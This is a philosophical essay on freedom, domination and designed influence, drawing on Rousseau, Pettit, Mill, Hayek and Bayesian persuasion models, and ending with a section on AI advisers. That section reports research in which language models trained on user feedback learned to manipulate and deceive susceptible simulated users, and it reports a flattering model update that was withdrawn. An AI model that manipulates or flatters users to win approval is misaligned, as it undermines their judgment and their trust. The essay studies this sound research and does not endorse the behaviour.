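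Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with living under other people's power, as long as they have the virtue not to misuse it. This would also excuse a reliably good tutor. Simpson suspects that the real wrong in slavery is inferior status, a view Niko Kolodny has developed at length. Pettit objects that, on this view, a powerful person could put things right just by behaving well. Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, would have no problem if her husband Torvald were thoroughly kind and regretted the power the law gave him. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, inferiority also requires the weaker party to be aware of the other's power in some way. Rousseau's pupil would then rank below his tutor only if he discovered the tutor's power over him. If the hidden tutor is as clear a case of subjection as Rousseau thought, inferiority alone can't explain what subjection is.

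### The village again

On Lovett and Pettit's account, whether the one-tradition village dominates the girl who stays home from the harvest festival depends on what the villagers know about each other. Suppose they all know that if one of them turns cold towards her, the others will follow, and that nobody will then trade with her or help with her harvest. They are in the same position as the café customers. She has good reason to fear any of them, although none of them has a plan for her life and they may never need to do anything. In another village with identical customs, nobody would mind if a girl stayed home. This second girl is not under anyone's power, even though both girls probably go to the festival and enjoy it. She may still lack an adequate range of options, in Raz's terms.

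A third village is harder to classify. Mill thought people are entitled to avoid someone whose conduct they dislike, and to warn their friends about that person, as long as they don't intend it as punishment. Suppose a hundred villagers each decide independently to avoid the girl. Lovett and Pettit distinguish consumers, who move prices without meaning to, from people who organize a boycott. By that standard, these villagers are like the consumers and do not dominate her, yet she is as isolated as if they had agreed to punish her. She may find it easier to win them over, since each can relent without worrying about the others, but until she does, it is just as hard for her to live differently.

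### A designer whom one can dismiss

Pettit does not object to interference when the person interfered with controls it. In an example that Simpson borrows from him, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, and they agree that the friend will wait at least 24 hours before returning it when asked. The friend frustrates the man's wish for a drink that night, but on terms the man set. If the friend instead kept the key out of concern for the man's health, or to annoy him, that would be domination.

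Suppose a woman hires a coach to turn her into someone who loves music. He plans the result in detail, arranges her evenings, keeps distractions away and steers her back when she loses interest, and she can dismiss him at any time. He acts intentionally, tracks her responses and may be the main influence on her tastes, but he does not dominate her as long as she really is free to dismiss him. She is freer in this respect than the girl whose neighbours would all turn against her together.

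The right to dismiss the coach protects her only if she knows that he is shaping her, as Rousseau's pupil does not, and if her decision takes effect whether or not he agrees. It is harder to keep him from influencing that decision. A coach who can teach her to love music can probably teach her to value his company, or to doubt that she could manage alone. If he does it by lying about how she would get on without him, he is misrepresenting one of her options, and Pettit can call that interference. But he might do it just by being very good at his job. She would then be free to dismiss him but never want to, much like the prisoner who has come to enjoy prison. An agreement that lapses every year unless she renews it after some months apart from him would protect her better than a right she has to remember to use.

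If she dismisses him after ten years, his power over her ends, but she keeps the tastes he gave her. Whether she can still revise them is a separate question. The girl in the village has nobody to dismiss, and she can leave only by giving up everyone she knows.

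## What rival sources of influence do for a person

A woman who can leave her village only by giving up everyone she knows would find leaving easier if some of those people already lived differently. Whether they were neighbours with no plans for her or missionaries who badly wanted her to convert, she would have somebody to talk to and somewhere to go. A large, mixed society may therefore help people because the influences on them conflict, and much less because nobody planned those influences. Rival persuaders who all want to change how she lives might do her more good than a village of people who live the same way and have no plans for her.

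### Mill's competing schools

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that the state should require every child to be educated and should pay poor children's fees, but should leave most of the teaching to others. He thought a general state education would mould people to be exactly alike, in whatever shape suited the monarch, priesthood or majority in power. The more successfully it did this, the more it would establish "a despotism over the mind". He would accept state schools, if at all, only as "one among many competing experiments".

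Mill objected to shaping everyone by a single plan, not to deliberate shaping itself. A church that opens a school usually hopes to turn out believers, and Mill was content to let it try.

Mill also wanted the state to examine all children every year. On religion, politics and other disputed subjects, examiners would ask only which writers or churches held an opinion and on what grounds, so an atheist could be examined on the evidence for Christianity without having to profess belief in it. Children would still grow up as churchmen or dissenters, but they would be better educated.

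Competing schools create variety across a country, but a dissenter's daughter at a dissenting school may encounter only one of them. Similarly, a country of a hundred villages, each with its own unquestioned customs, has a hundred traditions, but each girl grows up with only one. The examinations are meant to teach the dissenter's daughter the churchmen's case, but they do so rather weakly, because she would learn it from a teacher who rejects it. Mill says elsewhere in the essay that people need to hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them. By that standard, rival sources help her only if she can hear from them directly.

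### Hayek on following the same lead

Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) describes governments that had ended this kind of competition. Hayek observed that totalitarian states used much the same propaganda techniques as everyone else, but made all their propaganda serve one goal. He thought that competing agencies can persuade people of particular things, but that someone who controls every source of information can mould their minds in any direction. Even the most intelligent people, he thought, can't entirely escape this influence if they are cut off from other sources for long. Totalitarian governments aim to make people regard official goals as their own, so that they do what the planner wants without orders, as Rousseau's tutor hoped his one pupil would. Hayek thought that success in this was why people in these states felt less oppressed than outsiders imagined.

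Hayek also explained why a government that wants to control people's aims ends up controlling their beliefs about facts. It has to connect the official values with values people already hold, which usually means making claims about cause and effect. People must also believe that the chosen measures will work, so the government suppresses doubts about its plans and unfavourable comparisons with other countries. Eventually it extends this control to everything. Hayek reports that one regime, which he doesn't name, told chess players to stop playing chess for its own sake. Words such as "liberty" and "justice" also change their meaning. According to Hayek, if one of two brothers takes up the new faith, they can soon hardly talk to each other. They no longer share a standard by which one could hold the other to his own principles.

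Hayek responded to the argument that nobody should object to a designer because culture already shapes everybody. He attributed a version of it to intellectuals of his day, who said that advertising and the example of the upper classes already formed most people's opinions, so society might as well form them deliberately and well. He accepted nearly all of the premise, and thought that most people rarely think independently and would be equally content with whatever beliefs they were "born or coaxed into". But he called it a complete confusion to conclude that it makes no difference if everybody has to follow the same lead. He valued freedom of thought because it means any idea may find somebody to argue for it. A few people will then question what their contemporaries believe, and no one can predict which of their ideas will turn out to be right.

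This is a good argument about social arrangements, and one can accept it without sharing Hayek's view that central economic planning leads to totalitarianism. It is a much weaker argument that an ordinary person's aims are her own. Someone who unthinkingly follows one of ten leaders is as much a follower as someone who has only one to follow. She does benefit from other people's arguments, as a patient who never reads a medical journal benefits from doctors criticising each other's work. Hayek also thought people would always more or less conform to their community on questions of value, and that the special damage came from controlling facts. But the girl in the one-tradition village may know just as little about how people manage elsewhere, even though nobody has hidden it from her.

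### Alternatives, errors, allies and choices

Conflict between sources can help a person in several ways, and a source may provide some of these benefits without the others.

A traveller who describes life in another country gives a person another way of life to compare with her own, even if he doesn't want to argue. An opponent can expose errors without offering another way of life. Suppose villagers believe that the harvest fails when people neglect the festival. A sceptic has a reason to look up the years when everyone took part and the crops still failed, while the believers may never think to check.

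Someone who gives up the customs of her village needs allies who will still employ her, help with her harvest and eat with her. A library can't provide them, however many alternatives it offers. The villagers have less power to isolate her once everyone knows that a household down the road will go on trading with her, and it matters little whether that household agrees with her views.

Conflict also makes her choose. If her grandmother expects her at Mass when her friends from the union expect her at a meeting, she can't please them all. Mill favoured juries and local self-government partly because they exercise people's judgment, and a divided family might do the same. This is probably the least reliable benefit, since she can always go along with whoever makes the most fuss.

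Rival sources can provide any of these benefits even when they are trying to influence her. A missionary may be a better source of alternatives than an indifferent neighbour, because he will seek her out and has heard most of the objections before. Having more sources doesn't help if they all agree. Economists have a model of persuasion that makes both points precise, at least for the exposure of errors.

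### The prosecutor's investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially think the defendant is 30 percent likely to be guilty, and the judge will convict if she comes to think guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor must honestly report everything his investigation finds, but he chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run. The judge knows he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as he can.

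If he investigates nothing, she always acquits. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time. He does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 such defendants, this gives:

| | Evidence incriminates | Evidence clears |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
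| Judge's estimate of guilt | 30/60 = 50% | 0/40 = 0% |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

She convicts 60 defendants although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60 percent of cases. A rational judge's estimates of the probability of guilt have to average 30 percent over all the cases, because if she could expect the evidence to push her estimate up, she should have raised it already. Suppose she convicts in a share *p* of cases. Her estimate is at least 0.5 in each of them, so 0.5*p* can't be more than 0.3, and *p* can't be more than 0.6.

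The evidence does not make the judge more accurate. She wrongly convicts 30 innocent defendants, and she would have made just as many mistakes if she had heard no evidence and acquitted everybody, including the 30 who were guilty. The prosecutor has told her nothing false and withheld nothing, yet he has won as many convictions as anyone could. Rousseau's tutor could do much the same by answering every question about farming truthfully but choosing which farms the boy visits.

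### Adding an opponent

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, add a defence attorney who wants an acquittal and can also run any investigation he likes. On his own he would run none, because the judge acquits by default. When both attorneys can investigate, the only equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing his own investigation, is full disclosure. The judge then convicts 30 percent of the time and is always right.

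The 60 defendants whom the evidence incriminated, 30 of them guilty, show why. Suppose the defence runs one more test, which proves that one of them is guilty. Only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, which is just under half, so the judge now acquits all 59. The prosecutor can respond by proving that one of the 59 is innocent. That leaves 58 defendants, 29 of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all. Whenever a group still mixes guilty and innocent people, one of the attorneys is losing that group and can gain by proving a few of its members guilty or innocent, so the attorneys have no reason to stop until they have done this for everyone.

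A second prosecutor has no reason to change the original investigation, because he can't get the judge to convict more than 60 percent of the time either. The same would be true of a tenth prosecutor. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium for two prosecutors, because once one has revealed everything, the other can't take it back. Gentzkow and Kamenica find this prediction unappealing when both would prefer to reveal less, and suggest looking at the least informative equilibrium instead.

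| Who supplies evidence | Convictions per 100 | Wrong verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or the defence alone | 0 | 30 |
| One prosecutor | 60 | 30 |
| Two prosecutors (least informative equilibrium) | 60 | 30 |
| Prosecutor and defence | 30 | 0 |

So the judge benefits from hearing the attorneys disagree, and hearing more people argue the same side may not help her at all. The attorneys also try to influence her as deliberately as any designer would.

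The result mostly holds even when the attorneys can't tailor their tests to each other's findings. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, find that when rivals can run independent experiments, most conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss still end in full disclosure. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, had people play the game with one persuader and with two. Single persuaders chose noisy evidence, much as the theory predicts. Two competing persuaders, who took turns, together revealed more but still fell well short of full disclosure.

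### What rivals leave unsaid

Opponents have a reason to expose only what they disagree about. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a judge must decide whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession legally or by torture. The attorneys want opposite verdicts, but neither wants terrorist groups to learn how the CIA interrogates people. If both give this concern a weight of 16 in the model's units, they can leave the judge only 75 percent sure one way or the other. If the weight is above 25, they tell her nothing.

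The same thing can happen in a market. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two firms selling rival products. Either both products are good, both are bad, or only the second firm's is good. Each firm gains when customers learn something that favours it over its rival, so customers find out for certain whether the second product is better. If it isn't, they may never learn whether both are good or both are bad, since both firms would like them to think well of both. Skinner's cigarette companies were in this position. A company might point out that a rival brand was harsh on the throat, but none would gain by telling people not to smoke. Similarly, a girl whom several churches are competing to recruit may hear every argument about infant baptism and none about whether God exists. In the mixed town, she can hear those missing arguments from the atheist next door.

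The effect of competition also depends on what each rival may talk about. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which competition leaves people knowing less. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if they think the chance is above 50 percent. Each company can reveal whether its own drug will work for a customer, but can't reveal anything about its rival's. The table gives the share of all customers who buy from each company.

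| | Second reveals nothing | Second reveals |
|---|---|---|
| First reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| First reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each drug company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. If the two colluded, they would both reveal everything, and customers would be better off. But if each could also test the other's drug, each would publish the results, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Churches that have agreed never to criticise one another are like companies that may test only their own drugs. Such an agreement makes a town more peaceful, but its residents learn less from having several churches.

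### From verdicts to aims

The model's assumptions favor the listener. The judge reasons perfectly and can take in any amount of evidence without effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that, as a result, no one can drown out an opponent with useless messages, and that their main results depend on this. They also assume that persuaders don't lie and that anyone can investigate for free, whereas real persuaders do lie, and a village dissenter may lack the money or time to check the elders' claims.

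The model is also harder to apply to aims. Whether a defendant committed a crime is a question of fact, but it isn't clear what full disclosure would mean for someone deciding whether to be a nun or a nurse. Her decision depends partly on facts, such as what nurses earn, what happens to women who leave the convent and whether she would enjoy the work. Hayek's argument implies that anyone who wants to control her aims must control what she believes about such things, so rivals who expose errors protect her to that extent.

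But the judge in the model always wants the right verdict, and a designer of aims could change what she wants. Suppose the prosecutor first taught her to convict anyone at least 30 percent likely to be guilty. She would then convict everybody without any evidence from him, though the defence could still save the innocent by proving their innocence. If he taught her not to mind convicting innocent people, however, no proof would save them. Somebody would have to convince her that she ought to mind, and the model doesn't cover such arguments. For those, she needs what lets a pupil answer back, such as a standard she shares with the people trying to persuade her and some experience of winning an argument.

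### Framing, television and schools

In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published two experiments on how people respond to competing frames, which are descriptions of an issue that draw attention to one consideration. One experiment was about a plan to limit a city's growth, and the other was about an extremist group's request to hold a rally. In the first, they randomly assigned people to 17 conditions that varied which frames they read and how often. Earlier participants had rated some frames as strong, such as protecting open space (for the plan) and the economic cost (against it), and others as weak.

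A strong frame alone moved people's opinions. When people read strong frames from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out, and opinions stayed close to those of a control group that had read neither. A weak frame did little against a strong one and sometimes backfired. Strength mattered more than repetition, which is mildly reassuring if the worry is that one side will drown out the other. However, reading a few paragraphs in one sitting is very different from seeing years of advertising. These results suggest that a rival can stop a persuader from moving people. They are weaker evidence that people reach better opinions, because a frame counted as strong if participants found it persuasive.

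Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999 provided a test outside the laboratory. About three-quarters of the population could receive NTV, the only national television channel that was independent of the government. Whether an area had the signal was largely a matter of chance once the researchers had taken its other characteristics into account. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without it. They found that access to NTV:

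- lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points
- raised the combined vote of the major opposition parties by 6.3 points
- lowered turnout by 3.8 points

Enikolopov and colleagues also drew on a survey of 1,148 people, 61 percent of whom watched NTV. Support for Unity, the new pro-government party, rose quickly, from 11 percent of stated intentions to 28 percent of reported votes. People who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even when the researchers controlled for respondents' voting intentions a month earlier. The effect was smaller on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and larger on pensioners, who watched much more television.

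This fits Hayek's view well. Adding one rival to an otherwise uniform set of national channels made a large difference, most of all to people with the fewest other sources. The result doesn't show that NTV's viewers voted more wisely or more in line with their own values. NTV, whose owners favoured the opposition, was also trying to persuade viewers, and it too had the most influence over those with little else to check it against.

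Two studies of schools examine aims and values more directly. Davide Cantoni and four colleagues studied textbooks that China's government introduced in high schools between 2004 and 2010, with the stated purpose of shaping students' political views. Provinces adopted the textbooks in different years, so the researchers could compare students of nearly the same age who had used different ones. Their 2017 paper reports a survey of almost 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum viewed China's system of government more favourably, were more sceptical of free markets and had changed their ideas about democracy, broadly as the government intended. The evidence that they behaved differently was mixed.

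These were some of the country's ablest students, and they could learn from family, friends and the internet as well as school, yet a single planner still changed their views. This counts against the idea that having other sources is enough to neutralize a planner's influence, especially if few of those sources openly contradict him. But the study compares one official message with another, so we can't infer from it how much more the textbooks would have influenced the students without other sources, or how much less if rival schools had taught the opposite.

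Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth came closer to testing what difference a rival influence makes. In a 2015 paper, they used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 Germans in 264 towns and cities to study how attitudes to Jews varied with when and where people were born. Among those who had grown up under the Nazis, the share of committed antisemites was two to three times that in the population as a whole. The increase was greatest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

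One explanation is that in other districts, parents and neighbours gave children some reason to doubt what they heard at school and in the Hitler Youth. If so, deliberate indoctrination worked best where it reinforced prejudice that earlier generations had passed on without any plan. But the researchers couldn't observe what anyone said at home. Children in the more prejudiced districts may instead have been more prejudiced to begin with, or had more enthusiastic teachers. Rival sources may also come too late if they arrive only in adulthood. By 1996 these people had lived for half a century in a country whose schools and newspapers mostly condemned what the Nazis had taught them, and many still believed it.

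### Confusion and flattery

Conflict between sources may be much less useful than all this suggests. People who hear five incompatible accounts of how to live may give up on the question, as some Russian viewers perhaps gave up on voting. Those viewers weren't necessarily confused, since a government supporter who hears bad news about her party may sensibly decide that nobody deserves her vote. Still, the fall in turnout is no evidence that having more sources made people keener to use their judgment.

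People may also pick whichever source flatters them. A man who wants to leave his wife can probably find a friend, a novelist and a therapist who all think he should. Sources that compete for an audience have a reason to oblige him, whereas a single designer is freer to tell people things they don't want to hear. Rousseau's tutor at least got a spoiled boy to stop demanding walks. Competing flatterers resemble the two prosecutors more than the prosecutor and the defence, because they all want their listener to feel that he is already right, even if they differ over doctrine or brands.

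This objection is strongest against the claim that people need only hear rival sources. Raimondi's siblings heard one when they received the pamphlet about their dictator, and it did them no good. A person also needs to be able to compare sources, and needs some of them to care enough about her to contradict her. The girl's grandmother in the mixed town will keep telling her things she doesn't want to hear, and the girl can't easily replace her, whereas an advertiser who loses the girl's attention will change the advertisement.

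The objection does much less to support a single source. Someone who chooses the most flattering of five advisers has chosen badly, but can still turn to the other four when things go wrong. A man who leaves his wife and regrets it can go back to the friend who warned him. If one body controlled everything he heard, he might never learn that anyone had thought leaving was a mistake, or that it was one. A designer who tells people unwelcome truths can also stop, and they would have no independent way of noticing.

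The effect of rival influences also depends on age. A four-year-old whose parents contradict each other about everything can't yet weigh their views, because she has no settled concerns to weigh them with. Copp's account of upbringing suggests that she first needs to acquire some values. She might reasonably spend her early years largely within a single tradition, as long as her parents leave her able to question it and other people can reach her while that ability is still developing. If her village keeps out every outsider until she is twenty, it protects her from confusion, but by then she may have no practice at disagreeing with anyone.

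## Whether an AI adviser is a single designer

A young woman in such a village would be less cut off if she had a phone. She could ask an AI adviser (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that people consult about what to do) whether to stay and farm. The answer would draw on the writings of believers, atheists, farmers and sailors, so she would gain something like the variety of views in the mixed town. But one company trained the system, and a girl in the next village who asked the same question would get much the same answer, which makes the adviser seem more like Rousseau's tutor.

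The writers whose texts the model learned from, the people who rated its answers, the company that decided what values it should have, and the model itself all affect what the young woman reads. It isn't obvious that any of them chooses her aims, as a designer would.

### Who selects what

A language model first learns to predict a huge quantity of human writing. The writers all wanted something, perhaps converts or customers, but none of them had this reader in mind, and they will never find out what effect they had on her. Their influence survives later training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They use human terms such as "wisdom" partly because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. (This is the Joe Carlsmith who argued that Bob is free.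 The list of authors also includes several Claude models, so existing models had a hand in a document that shapes later ones.)

Raters then compare the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, point out that this method is technically neutral between value systems, and that the model may learn a goal that merely coincided with the right one during training. If thousands of raters slightly prefer encouraging answers, the model will probably encourage people about farming too, even though a rater comparing two answers about crop insurance has no intentions for a stranger's career. In Jongepier and Klenk's 2022 essay collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt similarly argue that manipulation by online systems that maximize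 engagement emerges from many people's behaviour, much as collective action does, and that nobody can trace it to one person's intentions.

The company that trains the model chooses the training texts, the method of rating and the intended values. Anthropic says its constitution directly shapes how Claude behaves. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and trains its models to stay within its boundaries. Within those boundaries, developers direct particular applications and users direct the work. A developer could come closer than OpenAI to being a designer. A seed merchant might build a farming adviser on the model and instruct it to persuade young people to stay on the land, if the rules allowed it.

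Companies have only rough control over the character of the AI they train. Askell and colleagues give the example of training Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. They worry that Claude would learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. That would affect its answers on many other subjects, and the company might not notice.

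| Candidate | What they select | Effects on a particular user's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of the training texts | Their own words | Unnoticed |
| Raters, and users who give feedback | The better answer | Mostly unnoticed |
| The company | Texts, rating method, intended values | Some broad effects intended, others foreseen or unnoticed |
| The model | Each answer | Depends on whether a model can intend anything |

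It may be that nobody in the table chose farming for this young woman. But the company does intend some effects on how people live, since the constitution asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. The company is more like a college that trains tutors for half the households in a country than like Rousseau's tutor, who had a detailed plan for one boy.

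### Manipulation without a manipulator's plan

Whether an AI adviser can manipulate someone when no one planned the result depends on whether manipulation has to be intentional. The philosopher Marcia Baron imagines someone apologizing for having manipulated a friend without realizing it. The apology sounds odd, which suggests that manipulators have to act intentionally. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) explain in *Online manipulation* that most philosophers accept some requirement of this kind. If manipulation does require intention and AI models have none, a model cannot manipulate anyone, though a person can use it to manipulate others.

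Some accounts of manipulation require more than a general ability to form intentions. Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator must intend the target to violate some norm for beliefs, desires or emotions. Kate Manne, by contrast, thinks people can manipulate unwittingly. In her example, a woman gives lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents serve to make them feel guilty, though she wouldn't admit even to herself that she wants this. In the 2022 collection, Jessica Pepp and three colleagues discuss the option of talking as if machines manipulate people without believing that they literally do.

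Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes a position between these. On this account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. he aims for another person to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
2. he doesn't care whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk calls this careless influence. It doesn't require deceit, ill will or secrecy. In one of Klenk's examples, Zaire works in online marketing and hasn't planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. If manipulation had to be hidden, her expertise would by definition have protected her from it, and educating people would be the remedy for online manipulation. Klenk doesn't assume that careless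 influence is always wrong, and suspects that parents are often entitled to use it on small children.

A speaker who gives good arguments can also be careless. Jongepier and Klenk describe a politician who doesn't care about the environment but discovers that voters do, and wins office by giving them sound reasons to protect it. On Klenk's account, she is manipulating them if she would have used bad arguments just as readily. A model that learned to win approval may be similar. It may give the young woman excellent reasons because raters reward them, but the same training would have produced flattery if raters had preferred that. One way to test this is to change the circumstances she describes. If she says that the farm is nearly bankrupt and that she hates the work, a method that reveals her reasons should produce different advice.

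Klenk's account still requires somebody to have an aim. Suppose a company trains its adviser to make people come back, and doesn't care whether the adviser's answers show them any reason to. The company then manipulates users into coming back, whether or not the model can intend anything. But suppose these conversations also leave the young woman wanting to farm, because she mentioned it once and the adviser was so enthusiastic. If nobody aimed at that, her wish to farm is a side effect, although her habit of returning comes from manipulation. Anyone who wants to call the side effect manipulation too has to follow Manne or show that the model has aims of its own.

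As with Sally and Natalie, the label matters mainly for judging who, if anyone, acted wrongly, and much less for judging whether the wish to farm is her own.

### Learning to influence people for a better score

Training can produce manipulative behaviour that nobody asked for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2025 conference paper, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while treating everybody else properly. Some attempts to prevent this made the manipulation subtler.

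Since the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often commercial systems do this to real people. It does show that influence can be very selective without being intended. The researchers chose a score, and whatever worked on each kind of user scored higher. A company that tested such a model on a few hundred typical people might easily miss the problem.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the measurements looked good and the company released the update.

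Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that on October 29, 2026, OpenAI changed the GPT-6 model in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language for people on its Free and Go plans and those who had not signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed only the model they get after reaching their message limits. Villagers can't revise a custom overnight for one group of people and leave it alone for another. A model's leaning may begin by accident, as a custom can, but it is no longer accidental once the company knows about it and can change it.

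### An adviser that remembers

Yaffe's robotic tutor, which monitors a pupil and corrects departures without intending anything, is a useful model for an adviser with a memory. Suppose the young woman says in January that she wants to take over the family farm, and the system stores this goal. In April she asks about a nursing course. The system mentions her goal, suggests part-time courses that would fit around the milking, and asks whether she is losing heart. In June she asks about jobs on the coast and gets a similar reply. The system detects and corrects each departure from the goal, although the goal was originally hers and nobody has a plan for her life.

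Weak correction can make a considerable difference. In the five-stage example, an adviser that reversed one departure in three would raise the girl's chance of staying on the path at each stage from 0.7 to 0.8. Her chance of becoming a farmer would then be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, roughly what two disapproving neighbours achieved.

She may be glad of the reminders, but she only mentioned farming in passing, whereas the man who gave his friend the key to his alcohol cabinet asked for help and set its terms. The October Spec has a new subsection on this. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should use a person's history to adjust its answers without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. If models follow that instruction, they should keep to nursing when someone asks about nursing.

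Mowshowitz also reports that the model should, when possible, work remembered information into its answers silently or naturally. This makes for better conversation but makes it harder for her to tell, and so to dispute, that mentioning the farm changed an answer. A page listing what the system has stored would help, but it wouldn't show her which answers those memories affected.

An adviser that adjusts to a user can also track something other than her stated goals. If she seems annoyed when it questions her plans, and it becomes gentler to keep her satisfied, it is adjusting to her satisfaction instead. After a few months it may hardly question her at all, whatever aims she arrived with, because her reactions have in a sense trained it. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased flattery broadly.

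### Thousands of conversations with the same adviser

According to Laukkonen and colleagues, more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. Many of them are talking to copies of the same few models. Human counsellors can mislead people too, but one may be too keen on university and another too keen on apprenticeships, so across a country their biases partly cancel out. The biases of a single model don't cancel out in this way, because all its copies share them.

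Suppose 10,000 counsellors each advise the same number of school-leavers. A counsellor's leaning is the change, in percentage points, that she makes to her clients' chance of choosing university. Leanings have a standard deviation of 10 points and are equally likely to be positive or negative. If the correlation between any two counsellors' leanings is *r*, the standard deviation of the average leaning is 10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/10,000).

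| Correlation between any two advisers | Typical size of the average leaning, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 0.1 |
| 0.1 (a shared culture) | 3.2 |
| 0.9 (copies that adapt to their users) | 9.5 |
| 1 (identical copies) | 10 |

The correlations are invented, but they show that human advisers' leanings can add up even when the advisers have little in common. People who went to the same kind of school and read the same newspapers will tend to make the same mistakes, so a culture can push a whole generation in one direction without anyone planning it. Copies of an AI model share mistakes to a greater degree. Askell and colleagues note that all copies of a given Claude model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

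A single counsellor who saw every client in the country would produce the same pattern as identical copies of an AI adviser. This is the best reason to treat millions of conversations as the acts of a single agent. The counsellor would not need a plan for the country to produce this pattern, just as a surgeon who is too fond of operating influences the care of all her patients simply by treating each as she thinks best.

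The case against treating the copies as a single designer is that they can't coordinate as an agent can. The copy that advises the young woman ordinarily has no information about her neighbour's conversation with another copy. If both women become nurses and nobody is left to run the farms, neither copy will detect the gap and adjust its advice. A planner who wanted a certain kind of village would divide up the roles, check progress and change course. The copies are more like Lovett and Pettit's two neighbours, who want the same thing but can't act together.

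That objection seems right, and it means the copies are one adviser but not one designer, though their shared leaning is just as large. The objection holds only as long as nobody supplies a plan. Unlike any one villager, the company could supply one by retraining the model or changing its standing instructions for everyone.

Defenders of AI advisers can also say that a model trained on many traditions passes on a plural culture. The young woman can ask for the best case for entering a convent and the best case against it, and get a better version of each than anyone in her village could offer. This is a real gain, especially if the village has only one tradition. But she has to think to ask for both. If she asks only what she should do, she gets one answer, and that answer depends largely on the training that came after the model's initial training on those traditions. A model's account of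 the convent also differs from a nun's, because the nun believes what she says and can let her stay the night.

Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system built to help people flourish could contain hidden value judgements, push users towards a limited set of values and present this as kindness. They want users and communities to choose which goals a system pursues, and many centres of oversight instead of one. The villagers' elders might then set up an adviser that always recommends staying, which would increase variety across the country but reduce it for the young woman. Even a rule that advisers should support each person's own choice is not neutral between traditions, since some teach that a daughter should let her family decide.

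### What the companies say they intend

In their documents, Anthropic and OpenAI both reject the role of Rousseau's tutor for their models. Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, says that Claude should not manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. On contested political questions, Claude should give balanced information and by default keep its opinions to itself. It may tell users it disagrees, but it should respect their right to decide matters within their own lives. It should also care about their flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude if, on reflection, they would endorse doing so.

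OpenAI has described a similar policy. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which covers an earlier version, said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that more capable models must understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. This creates a risk, which the October Spec addresses in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

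The email is an easy case. If the young woman asks about leaving the farm, the adviser has to choose which of many relevant considerations to raise. It could be completely honest and still have a large effect on her decision, like the prosecutor who reports everything he finds but decides what to investigate. Mowshowitz complains that several principles would already settle many of the Spec's new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases.

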